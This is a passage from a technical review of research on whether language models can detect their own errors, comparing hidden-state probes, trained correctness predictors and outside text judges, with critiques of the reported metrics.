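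False acceptance rates don't have this arithmetic problem, but they have a related one. The questions a strong model still gets wrong tend to be hard, and an equally strong model from another family might miss the same errors. A fairer test would give the same answers to several judges of equal ability.

Lu and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't involve bias, which is that a model that has already re-checked its work while answering has less to gain from checking it again. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

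Their results on reasoning training are easier to interpret. After this training, Qwen models became better at judging answers from other model families. The answers they judged were nearly the same before and after, so changes in the base models can't explain much of the improvement. Verification also helped more with maths, Sudoku and logic puzzles than with factual questions, as one would expect if checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

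### Learning from other models' mistakes

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, came closer to the fairer test. They fine-tuned two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict whether answers to MMLU's general-knowledge questions were right. Each model learned to predict the correctness of its own answers in one run and of the other model's answers in a separate run. They used about 10,000 graded answers for training and about 3,500 for testing, and scored each answer by the probability the fine-tuned model gave to "yes" as the next token.

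Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. It also answered more MMLU questions correctly, 83.5% compared with Llama's 78.3%. Greater knowledge of the material therefore seems to have helped more than having written the answer.

To remove this advantage, Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment without the answers, so the predictor saw only the question and the name of the model that would answer it. Qwen and Llama were now about equally good at predicting each model's correctness. When predicting Llama's correctness, Llama reached 77.6% accuracy and Qwen 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about whether they are right.

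These two accuracies can't support that conclusion by themselves. Llama was right on 78.3% of questions, so always predicting that it was right would have been about as accurate as either predictor. AUROC would be more informative. Fine-tuning a model to answer "yes" or "no" may also fail to bring out information that a probe on the original hidden states could read, which is what *Masked by Consensus* tests. The version with answers is better evidence. It shows that a more knowledgeable judge can outweigh any advantage of self-verification, but such an advantage could still exist.

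If a predictor doesn't have to be the model it judges, it can learn from the answers of many models. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and included the name of the model that produced each answer. They call this predictor a Generalized Correctness Model. The table compares it with specific predictors, which are copies of Qwen3-8B each fine-tuned on one model's answers.

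| Model being judged | Accuracy: specific / general | ECE: specific / general | AUROC: specific / general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.4% / 83.4% | 0.035 / 0.021 | 0.835 / 0.867 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 79.2% / 82.0% | 0.017 / 0.023 | 0.857 / 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 79.6% / 83.6% | 0.037 / 0.029 | 0.811 / 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini (not in general training) | 78.7% / 80.0% | 0.026 / 0.017 | 0.853 / 0.876 |
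| Qwen3-32B (not in general training) | 87.3% / 87.1% | 0.022 / 0.029 | 0.876 / 0.877 |

The first row is the most relevant to self-verification. Qwen3-8B predicted its own correctness better after training on eight models' answers than after training on its own alone. The general predictor also matched or beat the specific ones on two models whose answers were not in its training data. However, Xiao and colleagues trained it on as many examples as all eight specific predictors combined, about eight times as many as each one, so some of its lead may come from the extra data.

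The general predictor also did far better than a large model's untrained judgments of its own answers. On Llama3-70B's answers, it had an AUROC of 0.849 and an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.584 and 0.200 for Llama's own P(True). In a selective prediction test that allowed 5% of the given answers to be wrong, the general predictor increased the share of questions answered by 30.0% compared with Llama's own confidence, and by 10.8% compared with a specific predictor.

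Most of this skill seems to come from judging the answer, and some from the name of the model that wrote it. In a version that was given the chosen option without the explanation, removing the model's name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847.

Ranking transferred better than calibration. When Xiao and colleagues tested the MMLU-trained predictor on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.896, almost the same as the 0.895 of a predictor trained on trivia. But its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained predictor. Recalibrating its scores with 5% of the trivia data reduced its ECE to 0.031. An operator moving such a predictor to a new subject would therefore need a few hundred graded answers, but might not have to retrain it.

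The main comparisons show how much training on graded answers helps a text judge. This strengthens the suspicion that part of Gnosis's lead over general-purpose judges came from its training data. The comparisons don't include probes on hidden states, so we can't tell from them whether a probe would do better than a text judge with the same training.

### LLM-as-a-Verifier

Some methods don't fit neatly into any of the three views. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads records of two attempts at a task and scores each from 1 to 20. The judge can be the model that made the attempts, but it rereads the text without using the hidden states or probabilities from the original run, so another model could take its place.

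An ordinary judge outputs the most likely score. Kwok and colleagues instead average all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the judge gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 15 and a 40% chance of a 16, and gives another a 90% chance of a 15 and a 10% chance of a 16. An ordinary judge would score both 15, but the averages are 15.4 and 15.1. The full score for an attempt $\tau$ at a task $x$ also averages over $C$ criteria and $K$ repeated evaluations:

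$$e_{c,k} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \phi(v_g)\, p_k(v_g \mid x, c, \tau), \qquad R(x,\tau) = \frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,\,k} e_{c,k}$$

Here $e_{c,k}$ is the weighted average score on criterion $c$ in the $k$-th evaluation. Each of the $G$ score levels has a token $v_g$, which represents the number $\phi(v_g)$ and has probability $p_k$ in that evaluation. The three criteria for coding tasks are whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors.

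In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a right and a wrong attempt at speeding up a database query, and the comparison was run 100 times. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, it tied them 88 times and preferred the right one 12 times. Averaging the same scores, weighted by the model's probabilities, put the right attempt ahead 69 times, and a 20-level scale raised this to 77. Tossing a coin for each tie would have given about 56, so the probabilities contained extra information. Across many pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, the effects were modest. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, and combining the three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each alone.

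To choose among several attempts, the method rescales $R$ to run from 0 to 1 and turns each comparison into a preference:

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \sigma\big(R(x,\tau_i) - R(x,\tau_j)\big)$$

Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, since 20 attempts make 190 pairs. The method first arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares neighbours, so each attempt appears once in the first position and once in the second. It then compares every attempt with the few that did best. With three leaders, the two steps take 74 comparisons in total.

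In the main coding tests, one model judged attempts by others. For each Terminal-Bench task, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked one of five attempts by GPT-5.5, a much newer model, and this raised GPT-5.5's score from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Gemini chose among attempts by three models and reached 78.2%, a small gain over the 76.8% that the best of the three scored alone. Still, the results show that a judge can be useful without being stronger than the model it judges.

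In the self-verification case, DeepSeek V4 Flash reportedly scored 79% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a single attempt and 88% when it chose among five of its own. Sun and colleagues quote the higher score from the official release as 88.0% ± 0.6% and describe the attempts. All five passed on 50 of the 89 tasks and none passed on three, so the choice mattered for only 36 tasks. The model chose a passing attempt on about 28 of these. Choosing at random would have succeeded on about 20, if the 79% is right for these attempts. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* (2026) gives a score of 82.7% for the model's 0731 version, and against that baseline the gain would be about five points.

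This success at self-verification counts against the claim that a model can't catch its own errors, but it doesn't show that the model had an advantage over other judges. Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna judge the same attempts with the same method, and it succeeded on 24 of the 36 tasks, compared with DeepSeek's 28. But Luna gave its scores as text, without the averaging over token probabilities that the method was designed around, so the difference could come from the judge, the scoring, or both.

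Agent-as-a-Verifier also used Luna, but let it run checks. Some instances of the model turn the task into a list of requirements without seeing the agent's account of its work. Others propose a test for each requirement, run it and review the evidence, and a fixed program combines the results into a verdict. The method succeeded on 30 of the 36 tasks, but Sun and colleagues count a task as a success if any of the top-ranked attempts passes. Their verdicts can leave several attempts tied, which rarely happens with continuous scores, so this rule alone could explain the two-task lead over DeepSeek's self-verification.

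They attribute Luna's weaker result as a text judge to its scores, 77% of which lay between 0.45 and 0.55. If these scores are averages of the preferences above, much of the clustering comes from the formula. Because $R$ is between 0 and 1, a preference can't go below 0.27 or above 0.73, and the difference between 15.4 and 15.1 becomes a preference of only 0.504.

Running checks helped more clearly while an agent was working and could respond to the results. With Agent-as-a-Verifier attached, the same agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. It also took about ten times as long. The agent working alone didn't get that extra time, so some of the improvement may come from working longer rather than from better verification.

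## Do internal states hold information an outside judge cannot get?

When a probe on a model's hidden states predicts whether its answers are right, researchers often conclude that the model has private knowledge of its own correctness. In one example from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got a maths problem wrong and stated its confidence as 5 out of 5, while a probe gave the solution an error score of 0.93. The paper concludes that "the model knows it is wrong but does not say so".

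A probe can score well without using information an outside judge cannot get. Telling easy questions from hard ones is enough to raise AUROC above chance, and anyone who reads the questions can do that.

Privileged information is information about a model's correctness that its hidden states contain and an outside observer can't recover. Anyone with the weights can recompute those states from the text, so the observer has to be someone without the weights. The result then depends on how good the observer is, because whatever a weak observer misses will look privileged. Much of the disagreement is about which observer a probe of the hidden states has to outperform.

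### How much the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times smaller than Llama-3-8B, to turn each question into a vector. They trained a small network on these vectors to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. The network had no access to Llama's answers or hidden states, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

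An encoder this small holds few facts, so its success must come mostly from general properties of the questions. Seo and colleagues identified three: models are better at some subjects than others, questions with two possible answers are easier to guess, and some datasets list only one of several right answers. For example, one lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, though he also worked in others. Such datasets mark right answers wrong more often in some subjects, and a predictor can learn which ones.

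They also ran tests with some of these shortcuts removed, either by dropping two-choice questions or by using different subjects for training and testing. The table compares the question-only predictor with a probe that reads Llama's hidden states before the model answers.

| Dataset | Change | AUROC before: probe / question only | AUROC after: probe / question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Separate subjects | 0.888 / 0.826 | 0.703 / 0.576 |
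| Mintaka | Separate subjects, no two-choice questions | 0.771 / 0.667 | 0.728 / 0.616 |
| HotpotQA | No two-choice questions | 0.806 / 0.701 | 0.732 / 0.554 |
| Explain (long answers) | Separate subjects | 0.847 / 0.694 | 0.686 / 0.619 |

The probe performed worse on all four datasets without the shortcuts. On ParaRel, the question alone was enough to achieve most of its original performance.

Seo and colleagues subtract the question-only score from the probe's score and call the remainder self-awareness. They report that it grows when the shortcuts are removed, but the table clearly supports this only for ParaRel and HotpotQA. It hardly changes for Mintaka and falls by more than half for Explain. (The table uses each dataset's own baseline, while two of their published differences seem to use a baseline from another dataset.) The remainder also overestimates private information, since a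 larger outside model could recognise hard questions that the small encoder can't.

Hidden states weren't always the best source. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged its highest probabilities for the first answer token. With the shortcuts removed, this score reached 0.731 on ParaRel and 0.755 on Mintaka, beating the probe on both. So a single number from the model's output generalised better to new subjects than a probe using a 4,096-number vector, presumably because the vector offers many more shortcuts to learn.

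*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an even smaller benefit from hidden states. They improved the accuracy of correctness predictions by at most 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the variation between test folds. The paper argues that little benefit should be expected, because a model's hidden states must encode whether it will refuse a question, which the model itself determines, but need not encode whether its answer is correct, which also depends on the world. Azaria and Mitchell's argument that truth affects which text comes next partly answers this, but only for facts the model has learned.

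### Comparing a model's states with those of its peers

A fairer test needs an outside reader that is about as capable as the model itself. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues used other language models of similar size. They describe a hidden state as a combination of two parts:

$$h \approx z_{\text{public}} \oplus z_{\text{private}}$$

Information in a model's hidden states can be public or private. Public information is what any model could extract from the question, such as its subject and the people it names. Private information is specific to one model, such as whether it has retrieved the fact it needs. If only the public information helps predict whether the model's answer is correct, another model's hidden states should work just as well.

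The three main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each answered factual questions from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and maths problems from MATH and the grade-school set GSM1K. HotpotQA questions normally come with documents to read, but the models had to answer without them.

For example, Ashuach and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict Qwen's correctness from Qwen's own hidden states at the last token of the question, and others to predict the same labels from the states that Llama and Gemma produced when given the same question. They also tried an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, which turns text into vectors but doesn't write answers. They measured private information as the AUROC of the own-state probe minus that of the best outside probe.

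On the full test sets, there was no consistent difference between probes on a model's own states and probes on another model's states. Gemma's own-state probes led by about 0.02 on the factual datasets, but Gemma's states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' correctness, so its lead could come from representing questions better in general. Xiao and colleagues had also found that a model was no better than its peers at predicting its own correctness.

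Ashuach and colleagues argue that these comparisons can hide private information, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. If a probe used Llama's states to predict perfectly whether Llama would be right, the same predictions would also be correct for Qwen on about 800 of 1,000 factual questions, even though the probe contained nothing specific to Qwen.

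They therefore scored the probes separately on questions where the two models disagreed. They didn't retrain the probes on this subset, because Qwen is right on these questions exactly when Llama is wrong. A probe trained on them could predict Llama's success from Llama's states and then reverse the prediction. It would seem to judge Qwen very well, but only because of how the questions were selected.

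### What the disagreements showed

Own-state probes beat outside probes in all nine combinations of model and dataset on factual questions where the models disagreed. They had no advantage on maths problems. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks gave the same pattern.

The factual advantage is usually given as about 5%, but this is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC:

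$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}$$

An increase from 0.50 to 0.525 would be a relative increase of 5%. When Ashuach and colleagues added a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as another possible outside source, the three main models had raw advantages of 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers, and seven of the nine were statistically significant. At the best layer for each probe, the advantages were larger, between 0.030 and 0.081. The 32-billion-parameter model had a similar advantage in predicting its own correctness on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but none on Mintaka.

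The published differences and percentages imply that own-state probes had an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.80 on all factual questions, but only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements, averaged over layers. Even if the private information is real, a linear probe relying on it alone would be only slightly better than chance.

Selecting disagreements also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. The imaginary Llama probe that was right about Qwen on 800 questions would be wrong on the other 200. Any information a real outside probe uses about its own model's successes will likewise push its predictions the wrong way on disagreements. Ashuach and colleagues argue that harder questions don't explain their result, because difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally and the outside probes' performance fell more. But selecting disagreements would also make the outside probes' performance fall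 more.

The objection casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence. Outside probes are misled mainly if hidden states contain something specific to the model that produced them, which is what Ashuach and colleagues set out to show. But because of the objection, an operator can't use the difference on disagreements to estimate the gain on an ordinary mix of questions. On the full test sets, that gain was close to zero.

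A plausible explanation for the difference between facts and maths is that models differ more in what they remember than in which maths problems they find hard. Whether a model remembers who wrote a little-known novel depends on what it saw in training and retained, while a long algebra problem is likely to be hard for every model of a given size. The results by layer fit this account. For factual questions, the own-state advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliable about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. For MATH, it stayed near zero throughout. For GSM1K, the outside probes were ahead at most layers, but each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems.

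Ashuach and colleagues also replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns. Probes on these stripped questions kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance AUROC on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH, but none on GSM1K. For many questions, the topic and names alone predict success fairly well. This signal could be partly private to the model, since one model may know a person whom another doesn't, but much of it probably reflects how well known the person is.

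All these probes used hidden states from before the model answered, so the experiment measures how well those states predict success. A verifier can also read the answer, and a knowledgeable outside model may need nothing more to reject a wrong one. But writing an answer might also create private information that wasn't there at the end of the question. The results of *Masked by Consensus* don't settle either possibility.

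### When the judge can read the answer

Simple features of a finished answer can predict whether it is correct better than the model's hidden states do. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small Qwen models to write the conclusion that followed from a set of logical premises. They compared probes on the models' hidden states with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probes 0.818. The model often failed by writing a fragment or half a conclusion, which is easy to see in the answer itself.

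The result also depended on how the answers were labelled. When a program marked answers by matching keywords, the probe scored 0.856, slightly below the 0.870 for visible features. Keyword matches depend partly on an answer's wording and length, so a probe can predict them from these surface features without detecting whether the answer is right.

Villuri and colleagues point out that the visible clues were strong enough to explain the probe's success by themselves, so this result doesn't show that hidden states are uninformative. To remove those clues, they gave models a finished conclusion and asked whether it followed from the premises, allowing only "YES" or "NO" as an answer. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single change in meaning made the other half invalid. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "YES" every time, but a probe on its hidden states separated valid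 from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

Most of the information that seemed hidden was already in the output. The difference between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The "YES" logit was higher for every conclusion, but by a smaller margin for the invalid ones. Moving the cut-off, a one-parameter correction, therefore raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's lead over the logits shrank from 0.076 to 0.008.

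The comparison with logits doesn't show what an outside judge could do, because logits are internal signals too. A probe on the states of Phi-3.5-mini, a larger model from a different family, reached 0.990 on the same conclusions, better than the probe on Qwen's own states. Whether a conclusion follows depends only on the text, so a capable enough outside judge can determine it. A general-purpose text encoder reached only 0.642, and with no other comparison, that result would have wrongly suggested that the hidden states contained a lot of private information.

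The same caution applies to evidence in favour of internal signals. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that error detection improved by a statistically clear margin when a probe's score was added to eleven features of the reasoning text, including the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked. The hidden states therefore held information that those features lacked, but a language model that read the whole trace could use much more information than those features provide.

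### What Gnosis's sibling transfer shows

The Gnosis module trained with Qwen3 1.7B lost little accuracy when it judged larger models from the same family. Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude that hallucination has a similar internal structure in models of different sizes. But this conclusion depends on whether the module read the internal signals of the larger models or those of Qwen3 1.7B.

The released code for Ghasemabadi and Niu's *Gnosis* (2025) suggests that the scoring module reads the small model's hidden states, even when a larger model wrote the answer. In the usage example on the model card for the Qwen3-8B version, the program generates an answer, then passes the model and the text of the prompt and answer to a separate scoring function. This second reading recovers essentially the same hidden states when a model judges its own answer, but when the 1.7-billion-parameter model judges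 a larger model's answer, the module gets the small model's hidden states from reading the larger model's text.

This is an inference, because the paper doesn't describe the sibling test step by step, but the mismatch in vector lengths also supports it. If it is right, the sibling test shows how well Gnosis works without access to the generator's internal signals.

The module worked almost as well when it had only the text of an answer and not the internal states that produced it. For answers from Qwen3 8B, its AUROC lead over the Skywork reward model narrowed from 0.14 to 0.12 on trivia and stayed at 0.10 on MMLU-Pro. This suggests that the lead came mainly from training on labelled answers and from the module's design, not from access to those states.

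The small remaining differences don't measure private information precisely. They could overstate it, because the transferred module wasn't trained on the larger models' answers, and such training might close the gap. They could also understate it, because sibling models probably share much of their training data, and a small Qwen model may respond to a question more like a large Qwen model than an unrelated reader would. The largest losses were similar on trivia and maths, whereas the results of *Masked by Consensus* would predict a loss only on trivia. However, the maths competitions contain too few problems to support a firm conclusion from this.

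Gnosis may still be worth using even if a judge could get the same information from the text. It is a small module that runs on states the base model has already computed, so it can use much less compute than a second model that reads the text. The reason to use it would then be the saved compute, since a strong text judge with the same training could be expected to catch the same errors.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

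None of these comparisons gives an own-state verifier and a strong text reader the same training and then tests them on finished answers where models disagree. Xiao and colleagues' Generalized Correctness Models supply only the text-reading half. A decisive experiment would start with one set of labelled answers from a single base model and train three verifiers on it:

1. a module that reads the base model's own internal signals;
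2. a module of the same design that reads the signals of an unrelated model of similar ability as it processes the same question and answer;
3. a language model, at least as capable as the base model, fine-tuned to judge the text.

The main score would be AUROC on questions that the base model gets right and the outside model gets wrong, or the reverse, with facts and maths scored separately. Because selecting disagreements handicaps outside readers, the experiment should also report results on all questions, and on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. It should then combine the first verifier's score with the third's. If the combination beats the text reader alone, and still does with a stronger text reader, the base model's states contain information that these readers can't get from the text. If the benefit disappears as the readers improve, the information was available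 in the text.

Jan Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* comes closest to this. Kirin gave logic questions whose answer was "True", "False" or "Unknown" to a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs every token through the same layers four times. A linear probe made a prediction from the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only attempts that hadn't yet stated an answer. Kirin then fine-tuned two language models to make the same prediction from the text of those tokens.

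In the first experiment, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758. One text reader, DeBERTa-v3-large, reached 0.770, while the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, reached only 0.552. With only the Qwen reader for comparison, the hidden states would have seemed to hold a lot of information that the text did not. But DeBERTa's score depended on how the attempts were labelled. The answering model sometimes kept writing after giving an answer, and when Kirin labelled each attempt by its first final answer instead of its last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 and the probe rose to 0.777.

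A second experiment used 1,164 harder questions and took the first final answer from the start. Token probabilities and six facts about each question, such as the length of the proof it needed, predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did (AUROC 0.681 versus 0.683). Kirin then compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, which rules out difficulty as an explanation. The probe gave the right attempt a higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, DeBERTa in 72%, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies in 75%. Both the hidden states and the first 48 tokens of text carried information about the attempt itself.

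Much of that information seems to be about when the model answers. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the model stated its answer sooner in the wrong attempt than in the right one. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the rest. It may therefore have been detecting that the model was about to answer too quickly.

The evidence is mixed. In the first experiment, the probe beat DeBERTa by about 10 points on pairs of attempts at the same question when Kirin used cross-validation, but the difference was unclear on the 57 pairs held out from training. Results on grade-school maths and on a second version of the model were also inconclusive. Kirin gave the readers only the start of each attempt and didn't separately test questions on which different models disagree. Factual recall, where *Masked by Consensus* found its private signal, is the obvious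 place to test those questions with readers that get the whole attempt.

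## Which errors does a self-verifier miss?

Given one right and one wrong answer, a verifier with an AUROC of 0.8 scores the wrong one higher about a fifth of the time. The harm depends on which wrong answers it scores highly. A confident error is a wrong answer that the model gives consistently and with high probability. Asking the model again won't expose it, and it may barely show in the internal signals. If a verifier mostly misses confident errors, its average performance makes self-verification look safer than it is.

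### First-order and second-order confidence

Research on human decisions offers a theory of which errors a system can detect in itself. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, contrast two accounts of confidence. In a first-order account, one signal produces both the choice and the confidence in it. In a second-order account, a separate process evaluates the choice, much as people judge someone else's performance, and produces the confidence. The second account more easily explains why people often notice their own mistakes without feedback.

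*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. Token probabilities are the first-order signal, because they determine which token the model writes. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token. It writes "Sydney" only if "Sydney" has a higher probability than "Canberra", so comparing the same probabilities afterwards will favour "Sydney" again. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that a purely first-order system can't detect its own errors.

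A second-order signal could arise once the answer is complete, because the next token's hidden state is computed from the question and the whole answer. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

First-order signals can catch more errors than the argument against them suggests, because the chosen answer may have a low probability even though it has the highest. If "Sydney" gets 0.30, "Canberra" gets 0.25 and dozens of other words share the rest, a system can flag "Sydney" as doubtful from its token probability alone, but it can't tell from this that "Canberra" would be better.

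When an answer has several tokens, greedy decoding sometimes misses the model's most probable answer. Suppose "New" has a probability of 0.40 as the first token and "York" has 0.50 after it, while the one-token answer "Boston" has 0.35. Greedy decoding writes "New York", although the full answer has a probability of only 0.20 and "Boston" is more probable.

In Kumaran and colleagues' own data, the first-order signal does detect errors. In their main experiment, the average log-probability of the answer tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.76, slightly better than the model's stated confidence (0.74).

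### What Gemma accepted

The experiment used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma first answered each question without reasoning and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It then read the question and its answer in a new prompt and gave a verdict of "Y" or "N". In a third prompt, which also included the verdict, it stated what it believed the correct answer was.

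Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. About 82% of its verdicts were correct. Accepting every answer would have scored 75.5%, the share of its first answers that were right. Gemma rejected fewer than one answer in ten, but roughly five out of six rejections were justified, so a rejection was useful evidence that an answer was wrong. Accepted answers were only slightly more likely to be right than its answers overall.

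Treated as a two-valued score, these verdicts would have an AUROC of about 0.65, well below the 0.76 from token probabilities. The cut-off between "Y" and "N" is probably part of the problem. The small Qwen model that answered "YES" to every logic question had a badly placed cut-off, and moving it recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers it hadn't written. For 1,929 of the questions, GPT-4o supplied three wrong answers: a plausible one, a related but clearly wrong one, and one from an unrelated subject. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the related ones and 2% of the unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions.

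Gemma's apparent bias towards its own work may come from an uneven comparison. Its wrong answers occur only on questions it failed, whereas GPT-4o's also appear on the many questions Gemma could answer. Gemma can reject those more easily, just as someone who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital will reject any other city. A fairer test would show Gemma plausible wrong answers to the questions it had missed.

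After the third prompt, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, which cut errors by about 15%. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong ones it had accepted. About a third of the changed answers became correct.

Kumaran and colleagues point out that the improvement can't come from a lucky second sample, because they used greedy decoding. But the first prompt forbade reasoning, and answers to the third often included some, so part of the improvement may come from the extra room to reason. Asking the question again without a verification step would show how much.

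Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results. It accepted 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2%.

### A probe that predicts the verdict

If Gemma evaluates an answer after writing it, its hidden states should reflect the result before it is asked for a verdict. The earlier study by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues traced stated confidence to the first position after the answer. In this experiment, that position holds a line break, which the model processes before reading the request for a verdict. Kumaran and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden state at that position, about halfway through the layers.

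The probe predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, but even a probe that predicted every verdict correctly would accept 68% of the wrong answers, as Gemma did. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and only 0.46 with correctness. Kumaran and colleagues describe the result as extra information about the model's own accuracy, a claim that goes beyond what the verdict test shows.

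The appendix reports a result more relevant to a verifier, in which a probe at the same position predicted whether Gemma's second answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.891. Most second answers repeated the first, so a probe trained to predict whether first answers were right might do about as well. Part of its performance would still come from telling easy questions from hard ones.

The verdict results support a second signal. Among Gemma's wrong answers, token probability did not predict which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.481), while stated confidence reached 0.737 and the probe 0.958. Something other than the probability of the wording must therefore determine which errors Gemma catches. This second signal need not be more accurate than the first, and stated confidence predicted correctness no better than token probability did.

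To test whether the verdict depends on the hidden state after the answer, Kumaran and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces chosen hidden states and measures the effect on the output. They measured error detection with a statistic from signal detection theory:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of right answers accepted}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of wrong answers accepted})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A value of 0 means the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

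On 1,000 questions, $d'$ started at 1.17. Replacing the input vectors of the answer tokens with averages removed the answer's content and reduced $d'$ to 0.09. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, in one layer, raised $d'$ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the state at two later positions had no effect, even though probes could decode the verdict there too.

Deleting the state at the line break, however, changed almost nothing. The last token of the answer carries much of the same information, and deleting both states did more damage in the middle layers than deleting the last token's state alone. The state at the line break is therefore sufficient to restore most of Gemma's error detection but not necessary for it.

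Kumaran and colleagues also report that the probe predicts which errors the model can fix. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe at the line break predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.614, while stated confidence and the other visible signals together did no better than chance. This is a weak prediction. A classifier using only word frequencies and text lengths reached 0.585 at predicting whether second answers were right. If that figure covers the same 856 cases, the hidden state added little. The probe did somewhat better on Qwen, at 0.679 compared with 0.575 for the visible signals.

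### Wrong recall that resembles right recall

Gemma may have accepted so many of its errors because it produced them in the same way as its right answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true.

Text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago. A model can use this association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but the same association can lead it to write that he was born there. Cheang and colleagues call this an "associated" error. When the subject is an obscure person, the model has no association to use and may write the name of a large city, which they call an "unassociated" error.

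To separate the two kinds of error, they had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 factual sentences, then repeated each one while blocking attention from the subject's name. A wrong answer counted as associated if blocking changed the next-word probabilities more than it did for the average right answer. This gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The next table shows the AUROC of several detectors in separating each kind of error from right answers.

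| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject (Wikipedia page views) | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Token probability did not help detect associated errors. The hidden-state probe detected them better than chance, so the hidden states contained some information about truth, but far less than the probe's score on unassociated errors would suggest. Results for Mistral 7B were similar, with the probe scoring 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones.

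The selection procedure exaggerates the contrast somewhat. It defines associated errors as those that rely on the subject more strongly than the average right answer does, so they resemble right answers on one internal measure by definition. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, and found the same resemblance when they disturbed other parts of the computation. Their hidden-state probe also apparently read the end of the prompt, before the model had answered. A probe at the position after the answer, where Kumaran and colleagues found the verdict, might catch more of these errors.

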